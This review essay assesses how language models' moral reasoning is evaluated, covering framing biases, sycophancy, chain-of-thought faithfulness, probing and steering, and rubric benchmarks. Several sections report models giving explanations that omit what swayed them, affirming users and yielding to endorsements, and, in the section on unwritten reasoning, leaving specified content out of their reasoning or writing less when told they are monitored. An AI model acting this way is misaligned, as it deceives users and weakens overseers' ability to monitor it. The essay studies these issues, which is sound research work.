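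Some newer models had the opposite problem. GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning off showed almost no bias in the ordinary yes-or-no test. But with neutral labels it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether that was approving or opposing, with an effect of 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. The same tendency appeared with every other set of labels that Huang tried. The ordinary test may have shown little bias because a tendency to affirm and an aversion to the word "yes" cancelled out. Claude Sonnet 5 also tended to affirm, but less strongly.

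Reasoning reduced some of these biases but did not reliably remove them. Sonnet 4.5's 91-point gap shrank by 70 points, and Luna's tendency to affirm fell from 0.42 to 0.22. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the effect of position but left the effect of the word. Models also do not always reason when asked to. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning in 96.5% of its answers.

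Huang also measured the models' views without yes-or-no questions. In one method, models rated how acceptable each course of action was on numerical scales, with 24 variations in the scale and wording. In the other, models wrote in their own words what they would do, and a separate model recorded the decision. These measures agreed closely, with a typical correlation of .87 across dilemmas. They also agreed with the yes-or-no answers once Huang averaged those answers over the different forms of the question to cancel out the biases.

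Some earlier claims of inconsistency were therefore too strong. A model's judgment of a dilemma can be fairly stable even when its yes-or-no answers contradict each other. Wasson and colleagues warn that averaging can produce a ranking that appears in no single set of choices, but ratings and free-text answers independently support Huang's average over question forms by giving similar results. Wasson and colleagues' own average also mixed six levels of severity, and a model might reasonably rank serious and trivial wrongs differently.

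The biases still matter in practice. They were largest where a model was close to undecided and nearly vanished where it leaned clearly one way. A hospital that asked a model for a yes or no on a difficult case could get an answer that depended on which option it listed first. Huang's correction concerns only the form of the question, so it does not settle whether models favour inaction. It also cannot show that a stable view depends on the morally relevant facts, because Huang never changed the stories, and the models may have seen many of them in training.

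These are some of the most recent results on robustness. Huang also tested Claude Opus 5, which had only small biases of every kind when it used maximum reasoning. Luna and Opus 5 now have stronger successors, but Huang found no steady improvement from older models to newer ones, so we shouldn't assume the problem has gone away.

### Changing the facts

Fewer studies have made changes that ought to affect the moral judgment. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder and colleagues made small wording changes that greatly altered a scenario's meaning, and found that models' responses differed notably from people's. This kind of test can show when a model gives the usual verdict on a familiar scenario without accounting for what has changed. The study tested models from 2025 or earlier.

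*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) uses a case in which one physician, Dr Schmitt, bills a health insurer for services that nobody provided. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups, of 125 and 742 people, had already rated Bauer's moral character and motives on a six-point scale. Wu and Dreher collected the same ratings from five models.

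The table shows how much the average ratings rose or fell when Bauer reported the fraud instead of staying silent. The human figures come from the smaller group.

| Rater | Moral character | Sense of duty | Wish to help others | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | +2.55 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +3.62 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.21 | +4.95 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
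| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.62 | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.93 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

Every model's judgment of Bauer's character moved in the same direction as people's, so the judgments did respond to a relevant fact. The models differed from people in how they rated motives. People rated a whistleblower as no more eager to help others than a silent colleague, and somewhat more hostile. All five models rated the whistleblower as more eager to help, and none showed as large an increase in hostility ratings as people did.

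Correlation, the usual measure of agreement, would not have revealed this. For the smaller group, the correlations between human and model ratings of character across the four versions were at least .90. Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of .92 even though it rated Bauer's character almost identically for staying silent (4.09) and for going to a newspaper (4.08). With only four averages to compare, the correlation can be high even when one of the most important contrasts in the case is missing from a model's ratings.

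A model that differs from people may still be right, because the story gives no motive for Bauer's report and suspicion of whistleblowers may be unfair. The test of competence is how a model's verdict would change if the story did state a motive, for example that Bauer wanted Schmitt's job. People who saw more hostility in Bauer judged Bauer's character more harshly, and this link was clearly weaker in four of the five models. That is only a hint, because the models produced both ratings in the same response, so the link can't show that one depended on the other. An experiment that varied the stated motive could show whether a model's verdict depends on it.

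Wu and Dreher also told each model to answer as a German of a particular age and gender, so the models were predicting what someone else would say, like Levy's anthropologist. They might have answered differently if asked for their own judgments. The models also had to reply with numbers only, and all five are well behind current models.

The philosopher Seth Lazar is more optimistic. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he argues that current models are much closer to some aspects of moral competence than people widely believe, and recommends judging them by the best systems with reasoning switched on. This is a fair criticism of studies that use small or outdated models or switch reasoning off. It has less force against Huang, who tested recent models with reasoning and still found biases. Lazar's evidence in the essay is mainly the quality of a good model's answers to almost any moral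 problem, which is evidence of performance.

Lazar also describes research from his group in which models strongly favoured making users comply with rules, even when the rules were absurd, unjust or illegitimate. Whether a rule is legitimate makes a large difference to whether someone may get around it, so a model that treats fair and absurd rules alike is failing to respond to a morally relevant fact, even if its answers are consistent.

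### Taking the user's side

Whether an act was wrong does not usually depend on who is asking. Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that models affirmed users in 51% of cases where the human consensus did not. These models, too, were older than those of late 2026. The result seems to conflict with *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, which found that models agree with people where people mostly agree, although the two studies may have used different models, cases or questions.

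Sycophancy is an obvious explanation for the 51%, since preference training rewards answers that users like, but a model that was lenient with everyone would also affirm many people whom the consensus condemned. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could take a story in which Ann borrows Ben's bicycle without asking and returns it damaged, and have Ann, Ben or an uninvolved friend ask who was in the wrong. If the model sided with Ann 51% of the time when she asked and 45% when the friend did, only six percentage points would come from taking the user's side. The facts would have to be identical in each version, because people who describe their own quarrels tend to leave out what makes them look bad.

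Users can also put pressure on a model after its first answer. A competent judge should reconsider if Ann replies that Ben had told her to take the bicycle whenever she liked, but not if she only insists that she did nothing wrong. While researching a paper, Lazar asked Claude to help find forum posts by people who wanted advice on getting around unjust or absurd rules. Claude was reluctant and explained why, then became more willing once Lazar had addressed its concerns. Lazar takes this as a sign of open-ended moral reasoning. It may be, but a model that gave in to any second request would have behaved the same way. Repeating the conversation with an equally long and insistent reply that gave no reasons would show which explanation is right.

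## Do the reasons a model gives explain its verdict?

Researchers could ask a model what its verdict depends on, instead of varying the facts of a case to find out. Models readily explain their moral judgments, and many newer ones write out their reasoning before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text shows how a model reached its verdict only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that the reasons the model states are the ones that produced its answer. An explanation can be faithful or unfaithful regardless of how convincing it is.

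### Planting a hint

The usual test of faithfulness adds something to the question that might sway the model, then checks whether its answers mention it. Suppose Priya's brother has just lost his job and wants to rent a flat, and Priya tells the landlord that he is still employed. Researchers ask a model 100 times whether this was wrong, and it answers yes 80 times. They then ask another 100 times, adding that a professor of ethics sees nothing wrong with what Priya did, and the model answers yes only 50 times. The other 50 answers excuse the lie, usually by citing Priya's loyalty to her brother, and 10 of them mention the professor.

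The model would have excused Priya in about 20 answers without the hint, so the hint accounts for roughly 30 of the 50. The model acknowledged the hint in at most 10 of those 30, so in at least 20 answers it left out something that changed its verdict.

A model can reasonably give some weight to a professor's opinion, but this test detects when it fails to mention that influence in its explanation. If the model had written that it was deferring to the professor, the explanation would have been faithful, although the model would have done little moral reasoning of its own.

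Models often fail tests of whether their stated reasons explain their answers. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) cites 2023 work by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who found that models gave convincing but misleading reasons for biased answers. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which a model gives reasons for the option a hint favours without mentioning the hint.

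Researchers can also test the reasons a model does give. If it says Priya was wrong because the landlord might lose rent, they can add that her brother has a year's rent in savings and see whether the verdict softens. If it doesn't, the stated reason may not have affected the verdict. But the model might also object to lying as such, and either objection could be enough to produce the verdict on its own. Researchers therefore need to remove the reasons together as well as one at a time.

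Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested something like the professor's opinion on a large scale. They told nine models, including GPT-4o, that experts or most people favoured a particular answer to a moral question, without explaining why. When a strongly worded endorsement contradicted a model's first answer, the model switched about 37% of the time on average. GPT-4o switched in about 14% of cases and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in about 65%. Asking the models to write brief reasoning first made them more likely to switch.

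Kim and Flanigan mainly conclude that models follow good and bad moral endorsements equally often, whereas on factual questions they follow the good ones more. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because each moral question had two options and the models' first answers matched the benchmark's "right" answer only 50.3% of the time, which is about chance. If the benchmark's labels are unrelated to the models' answers, "helpful" and "misleading" endorsements both simply contradict the model, and we should expect them to have equal effects. It is still informative that models switch their answers, because an endorsement adds nothing to the facts of the case.

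### When the writing changes the verdict

A chain of thought can leave out some of what influenced a model's verdict and still affect that verdict. *MoReBench* (2025), a collection of moral cases for testing models, includes an experiment on this effect. The researchers recorded which action a model chose after its own reasoning, then replaced that reasoning with an argument by a human expert. Some of the arguments supported the model's choice and others opposed it. The supporting arguments served as a baseline, since any unfamiliar text might change an answer. For example, if opposing arguments changed 45% of choices and supporting ones changed 10%, the direction of the argument would account for about 35 of the 45 percentage points. The researchers concluded that written reasoning on moral cases is "moderately faithful".

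This experiment shows whether a model's choice depends on the text it is given. It gives less evidence about whether the model's own text is complete, because a model could follow any argument it is given and still not mention the professor when it writes its own.

*Principled Under Pressure* provides more evidence that a model's written reasoning can affect its decision. In two open models whose actions departed from their own moral judgments, thinking about what was at stake before acting brought the actions closer to the judgments. It did so more than a non-moral writing task of the same length, so the extra text alone can't explain the change. In OLMo-3, naming the relevant norm accounted for about a third of the effect, although the estimate is imprecise. A 512-token limit also cut off most of OLMo-3's reasoning. When the researchers raised the limit to 2,048 tokens in 16 scenarios,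 the decision changed in four of them.

### Thirteen models on Kohlberg's stages

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked whether models reason morally or only sound as if they do. They tested 13 models: four Qwen models, two each from Anthropic, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta, and the small Ministral 8B. Each model responded to six dilemmas about a man who steals a drug, a runaway trolley, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell a patient the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. The researchers asked for a plain answer, step-by-step reasoning, or an answer in the role of a moral philosopher. They collected three responses from each model for each pairing of dilemma and prompt type.

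They scored the responses using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops through six stages. In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, Heinz's wife is dying and he cannot afford the only drug that might save her. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should steal it and, more importantly, why. The table gives an illustrative reason for each stage and the distributions that Kasat and colleagues report.

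| Stage | A reason someone might give | Models | Human adults (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Punishment | He shouldn't, because he would go to prison | 0% | 5% |
| 2. Self-interest | He should, because he wants his wife with him | 1% | 10% |
| 3. Others' expectations | He should, because a good husband would | 3% | 15% |
| 4. Law and order | He shouldn't, because society needs people to obey the law | 10% | 50% |
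| 5. Rights and social contract | He should, because laws on property exist to serve people and her right to live comes first | 55% | 15% |
| 6. Universal principles | He should, because he would owe this to any human being | 31% | 5% |

The models' responses were mostly at the two highest stages, which most human adults do not reach. Size made only a modest difference. Even Ministral 8B averaged 5.17, and the averages for all 13 models fell between 5 and 6. The type of prompt made no statistically significant difference. Each model's stage varied little between dilemmas, which the researchers interpret as rigidity, since people's stages vary more with the problem.

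Kasat and colleagues also compared the stage of each justification with the action the model chose. The association was fairly strong, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave high-stage justifications for actions that the researchers considered typical of lower stages. They call this "moral decoupling". It was weakest in DeepSeek R1 and the largest Qwen model, both reasoning models.

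The researchers propose that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the moral development it normally reflects, which they call "moral ventriloquism". This fits what developers reward, since human raters tend to approve of answers that mention dignity, rights and preventing harm. It also fits earlier research that the paper cites. Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 often wrote reasoning that did not reflect how they reached their answers.

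### What a stage score can support

Another language model assigned the stages. GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and a Llama 3 model each served as the judge, and their average scores were close (5.42, 5.47 and 5.35). The scoring is therefore repeatable, but the three judges went through similar training and may all overrate the same phrases. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and the lack of any check against human scores. They also acknowledge that the scoring may be circular, because Kohlberg's highest stages closely resemble what developers train models to write.

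Using human judges would not remove the main difficulty. A model that weighed Heinz's situation carefully would write about his wife's right to live, and so would a model that had only learned the phrase. Both would probably be scored at a high stage, so high scores do little to distinguish reasoning from ventriloquism. People start as children, but a language model learns from a huge amount of adult writing, so it could skip the earlier stages and still be able to reason.

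The finding of rigidity has a similar problem. An argument for saving Heinz's wife and an argument for telling a patient the truth can both appeal to rights and receive a 5, though they concern different facts and recommend different actions. The study's own results show that the models' answers depended on the dilemma. Nearly all responses favored breaking a rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, nearly all favored following one in the doctor dilemma, and the other two dilemmas fell in between.

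Decoupling would be stronger evidence if Kohlberg's stages classified actions as well as reasons. Someone reasoning at stage 4 could tell Heinz to obey the law, or to steal the drug because marriage vows impose a duty. One of the study's analyses treats breaking a rule as the principled action that should go with high-stage reasoning. By that standard, a model that cites a patient's right to know and then recommends telling the truth has failed to act on its principles, even though its recommendation follows from its reason.

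Some supporting evidence is also weak. Part of the human baseline comes from people's choices in Moral Machine dilemmas, whereas Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons people give for their choices. The researchers also say that a Qwen model specialised for programming got less moral training and scored lower, but it averaged 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of the general-purpose Qwen model closest to it in size.

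The study shows that models of very different sizes readily produce elevated moral language, so an employer choosing a model to advise nurses should not be impressed that it talks about dignity. The study did not directly test whether dignity affects the verdict. To test this, researchers could change the drug from a cure to a cosmetic cream and see whether a model that had defended the theft by appealing to human life still defended it. Kasat and colleagues suggest a related test for future work, using pairs of dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding response conflicts with the right action.

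### Reading and changing a model's internal activity

Kasat and colleagues accept that they would need evidence from inside the models to establish their hypothesis. At each layer, or step of its computation, a model represents the text so far as a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B). A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. Researchers set the weights so that the total is high for one kind of text, such as descriptions of cruelty, and low for another, such as descriptions of bad table manners. If the probe can then sort texts that weren't used to set the weights, the numbers contain information about the difference between the two kinds.

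Yu and colleagues used a simple version of this method in their study of 14 models. They took about 200 short scenarios for each of the five moral concerns and for breaches of social convention. To find a direction for care, for example, they averaged a model's activity over the care scenarios and subtracted its average over the contrasting ones. If the activity consisted of only two numbers, and averaged (3, 1) for the care scenarios and (1, 1) for the others, the difference would be (2, 0), which points along the first number. A new text with activity (2.5, 4) would then score 2.5 for care.

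On Reddit posts that people had already labelled, these directions picked out moral posts better than chance, but often not by much. In the best base model, Qwen2.5-7B, a randomly chosen post about a moral concern outscored a randomly chosen one about social norms 66% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. For loyalty, the median across the base models was 56%. Even these figures come from whichever layer separated the posts best. All 14 models also represented loyalty and authority almost identically, and 12 of them placed fairness closer to authority than to care.

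Probes only read a model's activity, whereas a steering experiment changes it. While the model is computing its answer, researchers add a multiple of the direction to its activity:

new activity = old activity + strength × direction

In the two-number example, steering towards care with a strength of 1 would change (2.5, 4) to (3.5, 4). Yu and colleagues used this method to shift the models' questionnaire answers, which moved roughly in proportion to the strength. They also broke the directions into narrower features, such as one for physical suffering and another for emotional distress. Steering with ten of these features at once usually had a stronger effect than steering with the whole direction.

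### Information that a model has and information that it uses

A probe might be able to read from a model's activity that the landlord in Priya's case has a red front door, but that wouldn't show that the door affected the verdict. Likewise, if a probe finds something morally relevant, such as the landlord's risk of losing rent, that doesn't by itself show that the risk affected the verdict.

Measuring how much of a model's activity seems to be about ethics doesn't solve this problem. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) examined one model's activity on 54 moral prompts, using descriptions of parts of the network written by another AI system. It points out that a small share of ethics-related activity doesn't mean that ethics plays a small role, and that prominent activity may have no effect on the answer. To find out which activity contributes causally, researchers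 have to change it and see whether the answer changes.

Steering is an intervention, so the study by Yu and colleagues is better evidence than probing alone. But it doesn't show that a model relies on the care direction when it judges a case without steering, because steering could change its answers through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. Steering also had broad effects, shifting the models' answers about their political views and general values.

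In a more direct experiment, researchers would run the model on the original version of her case and on the version in which her brother has savings, then copy the activity that represents the landlord's risk from the first run into the second. If the model then condemned the lie as often as in the original, information about the risk would have caused the difference in verdicts. Copying the activity that represents the colour of the door should not change the verdicts.

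Similar methods can help show when a model settled on its answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* calls an answer "pre-committed" if the model determined it before writing its reasoning, and investigates whether researchers can read that answer from the model's activity and change it by steering. *Catching rationalization in the act* trained probes on activity just before the first word of reasoning to predict whether the model would rationalise a hint. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026), probing activity at the answer itself was the most consistently effective way to detect reliance on a hint, including when the model did its intermediate reasoning internally instead of in words. A model's activity can therefore show an influence that its explanation omits.

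### Reasoning that models do not write down

Newer models have less need to write out their reasoning than older ones did. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控?* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without writing any steps, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

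*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a similar estimate, probably 15 to 40 minutes, based on a wider range of tasks. Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that need several steps in sequence, including puzzles about what a character falsely believes. Judging a deception like Priya's also involves keeping track of false beliefs.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, traces models' ability to reason without writing partly to pretraining. Base models that predict text better can work out more without writing, and some changes to architecture also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also make it easier to control what a model puts in its chain of thought. The researchers describe measures of reasoning without writing and of control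 over the chain of thought as imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

The UK institute's tests support the same conclusion. 凤凰网 reports that recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models do this without being told to. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told they were being monitored.

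None of this research is about moral questions, but it affects how we should read the moral reasons a model writes. Few people need 40 minutes to judge Priya's lie or the robbery in the alley, so a model that can do that much mathematics without writing may well be able to weigh a landlord's risk against a brother's need without writing either. Its paragraph about loyalty could then be a summary for the reader, accurate or not, that played no part in reaching the verdict. If a model doesn't write about weighing the considerations, that is also poor evidence that it didn't weigh them.

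Written reasoning is still worth reading. OpenAI's earlier study *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitoring chains of thought was substantially more effective than monitoring only actions and final outputs in almost every setting. Models that thought for longer also tended to be easier to monitor. Written reasoning deserves the most trust when the model couldn't do the task without it, which might be true of a dispute over a will with eight relatives and thirty years of letters, but probably isn't true of a one-paragraph dilemma.

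### Two readings of a mismatch

Suppose a model's explanation of Priya's case mentions only loyalty, and tests show that loyalty made no difference to the verdict. The model could still have reached its verdict from relevant considerations that its explanation omits, like a person who justifies a sound intuition badly. A sceptic may therefore be wrong to infer that the model did no moral reasoning and added a respectable argument afterwards, as in moral ventriloquism.

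The mismatch shows only that the explanation is wrong. To settle the question, researchers have to find out what did affect the verdict. If the model condemned Priya's lie 80% of the time when the landlord might lose rent and 30% of the time when her brother had savings, it would be responding to the landlord's risk even if it never mentioned it. If the savings made no difference but the professor's opinion did, the verdict would depend on an endorsement. The risk and the professor's opinion could also both affect the same model's verdict.

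The model's apparent response to the landlord's risk could still be an association with the word "savings". Rewording the case or transplanting the model's internal activity that represents the risk would help to rule that out. If the effect survived, the second reading would be the better one. The hint experiments give more support to the sceptic, at least for the answers that changed, because the only change to the case was who agreed with whom.

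A match between reasons and verdict is also ambiguous, because a model that settles on its verdict first can easily find reasons to fit it. Even a perfect association between justification and action could therefore result from rationalisation. But reasons written after the verdict can still be faithful, as when a model condemns the robbery because of the threat and then cites the threat.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models gave the same answer with and without written reasoning mostly on questions where they already leaned strongly one way. Their reasoning was more likely to be unfaithful where they leaned only weakly. If moral questions follow the same pattern, a model's explanation of its verdict on the robbery may be accurate even if the model didn't need it to reach that verdict. Its explanations will be least reliable in close cases,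 where people have most reason to ask for them.

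## Can moral reasoning be graded without relying on impressions?

Researchers can grade a model's moral reasoning by splitting it into parts and scoring each part against a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should include or avoid. A teacher can mark an essay about Priya's lie the same way, without deciding whether the student is virtuous. The teacher can give one mark for noticing that the landlord might lose rent, another for weighing that risk against the brother's need for a home, another for reaching a conclusion that follows, and another for asking whether the brother has savings.

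Until recently, few researchers had graded models' moral reasoning without relying on impressions. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and mid-2025 that tested language models on morality. All but one collected verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers. Only 33 asked for justifications, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. Twenty-three tested whether models could tell which facts mattered, and three tested whether a model knew when it needed more information. None checked whether the justifications were related to how the model reached its verdict.

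Snoswell and colleagues' main complaint is that almost every paper gave models short scenarios with everything irrelevant already removed. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the rest. The figure is rhetorical, but the complaint is fair, because someone who hears Priya's story in two sentences never has to pick the lie out of a long phone call about deposits, parking and the boiler.

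They also object to marking verdicts against a single right answer, because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions. They would rather ask whether a verdict falls within a reasonable range, has adequate reasons behind it and fits the model's verdicts on similar cases. When a model gets something wrong, they would ask whether the mistake was reasonable. Only ten of the papers measured whether verdicts were reasonable in this sense.

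### Hiding what matters among what doesn't

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, built a test to fill some of these gaps. They gave it to people and to six models from early 2025 or before, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each person or model read a case, listed up to five morally relevant features, and divided 100 points among them by importance. They also explained why each feature mattered, recommended an action, and identified what other information would be useful. Raters recruited online then read two responses to the same case, without knowing who had written them, and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

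Twelve of the cases came from existing datasets. In one, a technology reviewer called Emma receives a product that she finds poor and possibly harmful to users. She has to choose between criticising it publicly, which could damage the company's reputation, and staying silent to protect her relationship with the company. The question contains nearly everything a responder needs. The 2025 version of *Discerning What Matters* lists, in an appendix, five ways such stories give the answer away. Their writers keep only the facts that matter, use loaded words such as "steal", present an explicit choice, leave out distractions, and rely on readers to assume that whatever a story mentions is relevant.

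The researchers wrote another twelve cases in which the morally relevant details are harder to pick out. In one, Ethan visits a home for a cat rescue to see whether it is suitable. Boxes cover the floor, and three thin children in clothes with holes try to hug him. The story also mentions that Ethan is tall and bisexual, that it has rained, and that a train is passing. He reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat and tells his boss what he saw, and she tells him not to tell anyone else. Nobody in the story mentions neglect, so the responder has to notice that the children may need help more than the cat does.

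For each set of cases, 22 members of the public wrote answers to three cases each. Twelve professional moral philosophers also answered the cluttered cases. The researchers selected the best human answer to each case and used each model's first answer. They analysed the raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every responder a strength, β, so that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

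Members of the public have a β of 0. GPT-4o's β for identifying features in the standard cases was 0.33, so raters would prefer its list to one from a member of the public about 58% of the time. The table shows which models differed significantly from members of the public.

| Task | Standard cases | Cluttered cases |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant features | GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet better | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 worse |
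| Weighing them | GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet better | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash worse |
| Explaining why they matter | GPT-4o better | No clear difference |
| Reaching a conclusion | Llama 3.3 better | No clear difference |
| Noticing missing information | DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash better | Gemini 1.5 Flash better |

No model did significantly worse than people on any task in the standard cases. In the cluttered cases, Claude's β for identifying features was −0.35, so its list would win only about 41% of the time. Kilov and colleagues conclude that existing tests may substantially overestimate how well models reason morally, because the tests don't require models to work out what is relevant.

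That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it, because too much changed between the two sets. The cluttered cases were new, used plainer language and told different stories. Different people also wrote the human answers that define zero on the scale, so the models would seem to get worse if the new group wrote better answers. Giving responders the same story with and without the clutter would have been a cleaner test. Some of the cluttered cases also present an explicit choice, such as whether a man should have his dying grandmother's life support switched off as she asked. The researchers made 35 comparisons in the cluttered cases, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. Only Claude's two poor results are clearly strong enough to remain significant after a standard correction for this.

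The human answers were also better than typical ones. If the researchers picked well, the best of five answers would on average beat about five-sixths of all answers, so a model that matches it is probably doing better than the median person. Only three philosophers answered each case, so the researchers had fewer of their answers to choose from. The philosophers did no better than members of the public on any task.

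### Who can recognise a good moral reasoner?

Moral philosophers may reason no better than other people about everyday problems, or they may reason better but raters without their training couldn't see it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and neither could any other experiment that relied on the same kind of raters.

The philosopher Michael Cholbi discussed this difficulty in 2007 as the credentials problem. People who aren't moral experts need some way to identify those who are, and it is hard to see what that could be. We can check whether a weather forecaster is any good without knowing meteorology, by comparing the forecasts with the weather. Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that morality seems to offer no such independent check. To assess a moral adviser's record, we would have to know which past verdicts were right, and if we knew that, we would have much less need for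 the adviser.

The problem is less severe for some parts of reasoning than for others. People who overlook a consideration, such as the children in Ethan's story, often recognise its importance once someone points it out. Readers can also catch contradictions and invented facts without being moral experts. It is much harder to check how much a consideration should count, for example whether a suspicion of neglect is strong enough to justify defying an employer. We should therefore trust a rubric's list of considerations more than the weights it gives them.

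Agreement among lay raters doesn't solve the credentials problem. In the two experiments by Kilov and colleagues, an average of 72% and 73% of raters chose the more popular response in each comparison. If the nine to twelve people who judged a typical comparison had all guessed, the larger group would still have averaged between 61% and 64%. The raters agreed more than that, but possibly because they all liked the same tidy prose. The researchers acknowledge that differences in style may have influenced the choices. Each rater also answered all five questions about the same pair of responses, so a halo effect could easily have carried over from one question to the next.

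A doctorate in ethics is mainly evidence that someone knows the arguments, and it doesn't prove that their verdicts are right. Specialists can also be worse than we might expect at telling a philosopher's answers from a language model's, even in their own field. In 2023, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser reported training GPT-3 further on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, collected four answers to each from the model, and had experts on Dennett's work pick out the real answer from the five. The experts were right about half the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing and the 80% that the researchers had predicted. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts.

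The experiment counts against the idea that a specialist can read a paragraph and sense whether real philosophical thought produced it, although the experts were identifying an author rather than judging an argument. The task would probably be harder now, because current models are far stronger than GPT-3. If experts can't rely on such impressions, it is better to ask them for something more specific than an overall opinion.

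### Twenty-three thousand criteria

*MoReBench* grades moral reasoning against criteria from 53 specialists, most with doctorates. They wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 moral scenarios, at least 20 for each. In about three-fifths of the scenarios, the model advises a person. In the rest, it acts on its own, for instance as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A second specialist reviewed the criteria for each scenario.

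In one scenario, a student wants to take a German shepherd to college. The student's psychologist has refused to write a letter saying the dog is needed for emotional support, so the student is considering buying such a letter online. One criterion, weighted +2, is that the response honestly assesses whether a small dormitory room is a "suitable and humane environment" for a large, active dog. A response can meet this criterion whether or not it advises buying the letter.

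A response's score is in effect the share of the total weight it gets right, and avoiding something detrimental counts as getting it right. Suppose a rubric has criteria weighted +3, +2, +1 and −3, for a total weight of 9. A response that meets the +3 and +1 criteria, misses the +2 and avoids the −3 would score (3 + 1 + 3) / 9, or 78%.

This design deals with two weaknesses of ordinary ratings. A halo effect is less likely when judging whether a paragraph mentions the size of the room than when judging whether its writer is wise. The score also doesn't depend much on which conclusion an argument reaches. To check this, the researchers had specialists write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the scenarios. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

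In the original 2025 study, the researchers scored the models' chains of thought, which on average satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about integrating conflicting considerations. The smallest model did best in three of the five model families, and a medium-sized one in the other two. The researchers suggest that larger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If so, the rubric partly measures how much a model writes, and a model that silently weighed the dog's needs against the student's would get no credit for it.

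In June 2026, Zhu and Lazar scored thirteen newer models on their final responses to the 500 public scenarios. The average was 70.9 out of 100. The researchers argued that many of the criteria were unfair. The specialists for *MoReBench* were instructed to write criteria that most good responses would meet, but some criteria required one particular line of argument. In a scenario about a patient who is reluctant to take medication, for example, a response had to explain that refusing would leave the therapist with an unclear path forward. GPT-5.4 reworded this criterion to require the practical implications of declining medication, including how it may affect treatment. Together, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reworded 44% of the criteria, and the average score rose to 89.3.

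| Model | Original criteria | Reworded criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B (small) | 72.4 | 89.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B (small) | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 84.2 |

Some of the original criteria seem too narrow, so a missing 30 points isn't good evidence that models reason badly. But the reworded criteria hardly separate a model with four billion parameters from GPT-5.4. Small models may be this good at analysing written dilemmas, as Zhu and Lazar believe, or the new criteria may be so broad that almost any sensible-sounding response meets them. The specialists who tested *MoReBench* also wrote deliberately poor and mediocre arguments, which received significantly different scores from the good ones under the original criteria. Scoring those arguments against the reworded criteria would help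 show which explanation is right.

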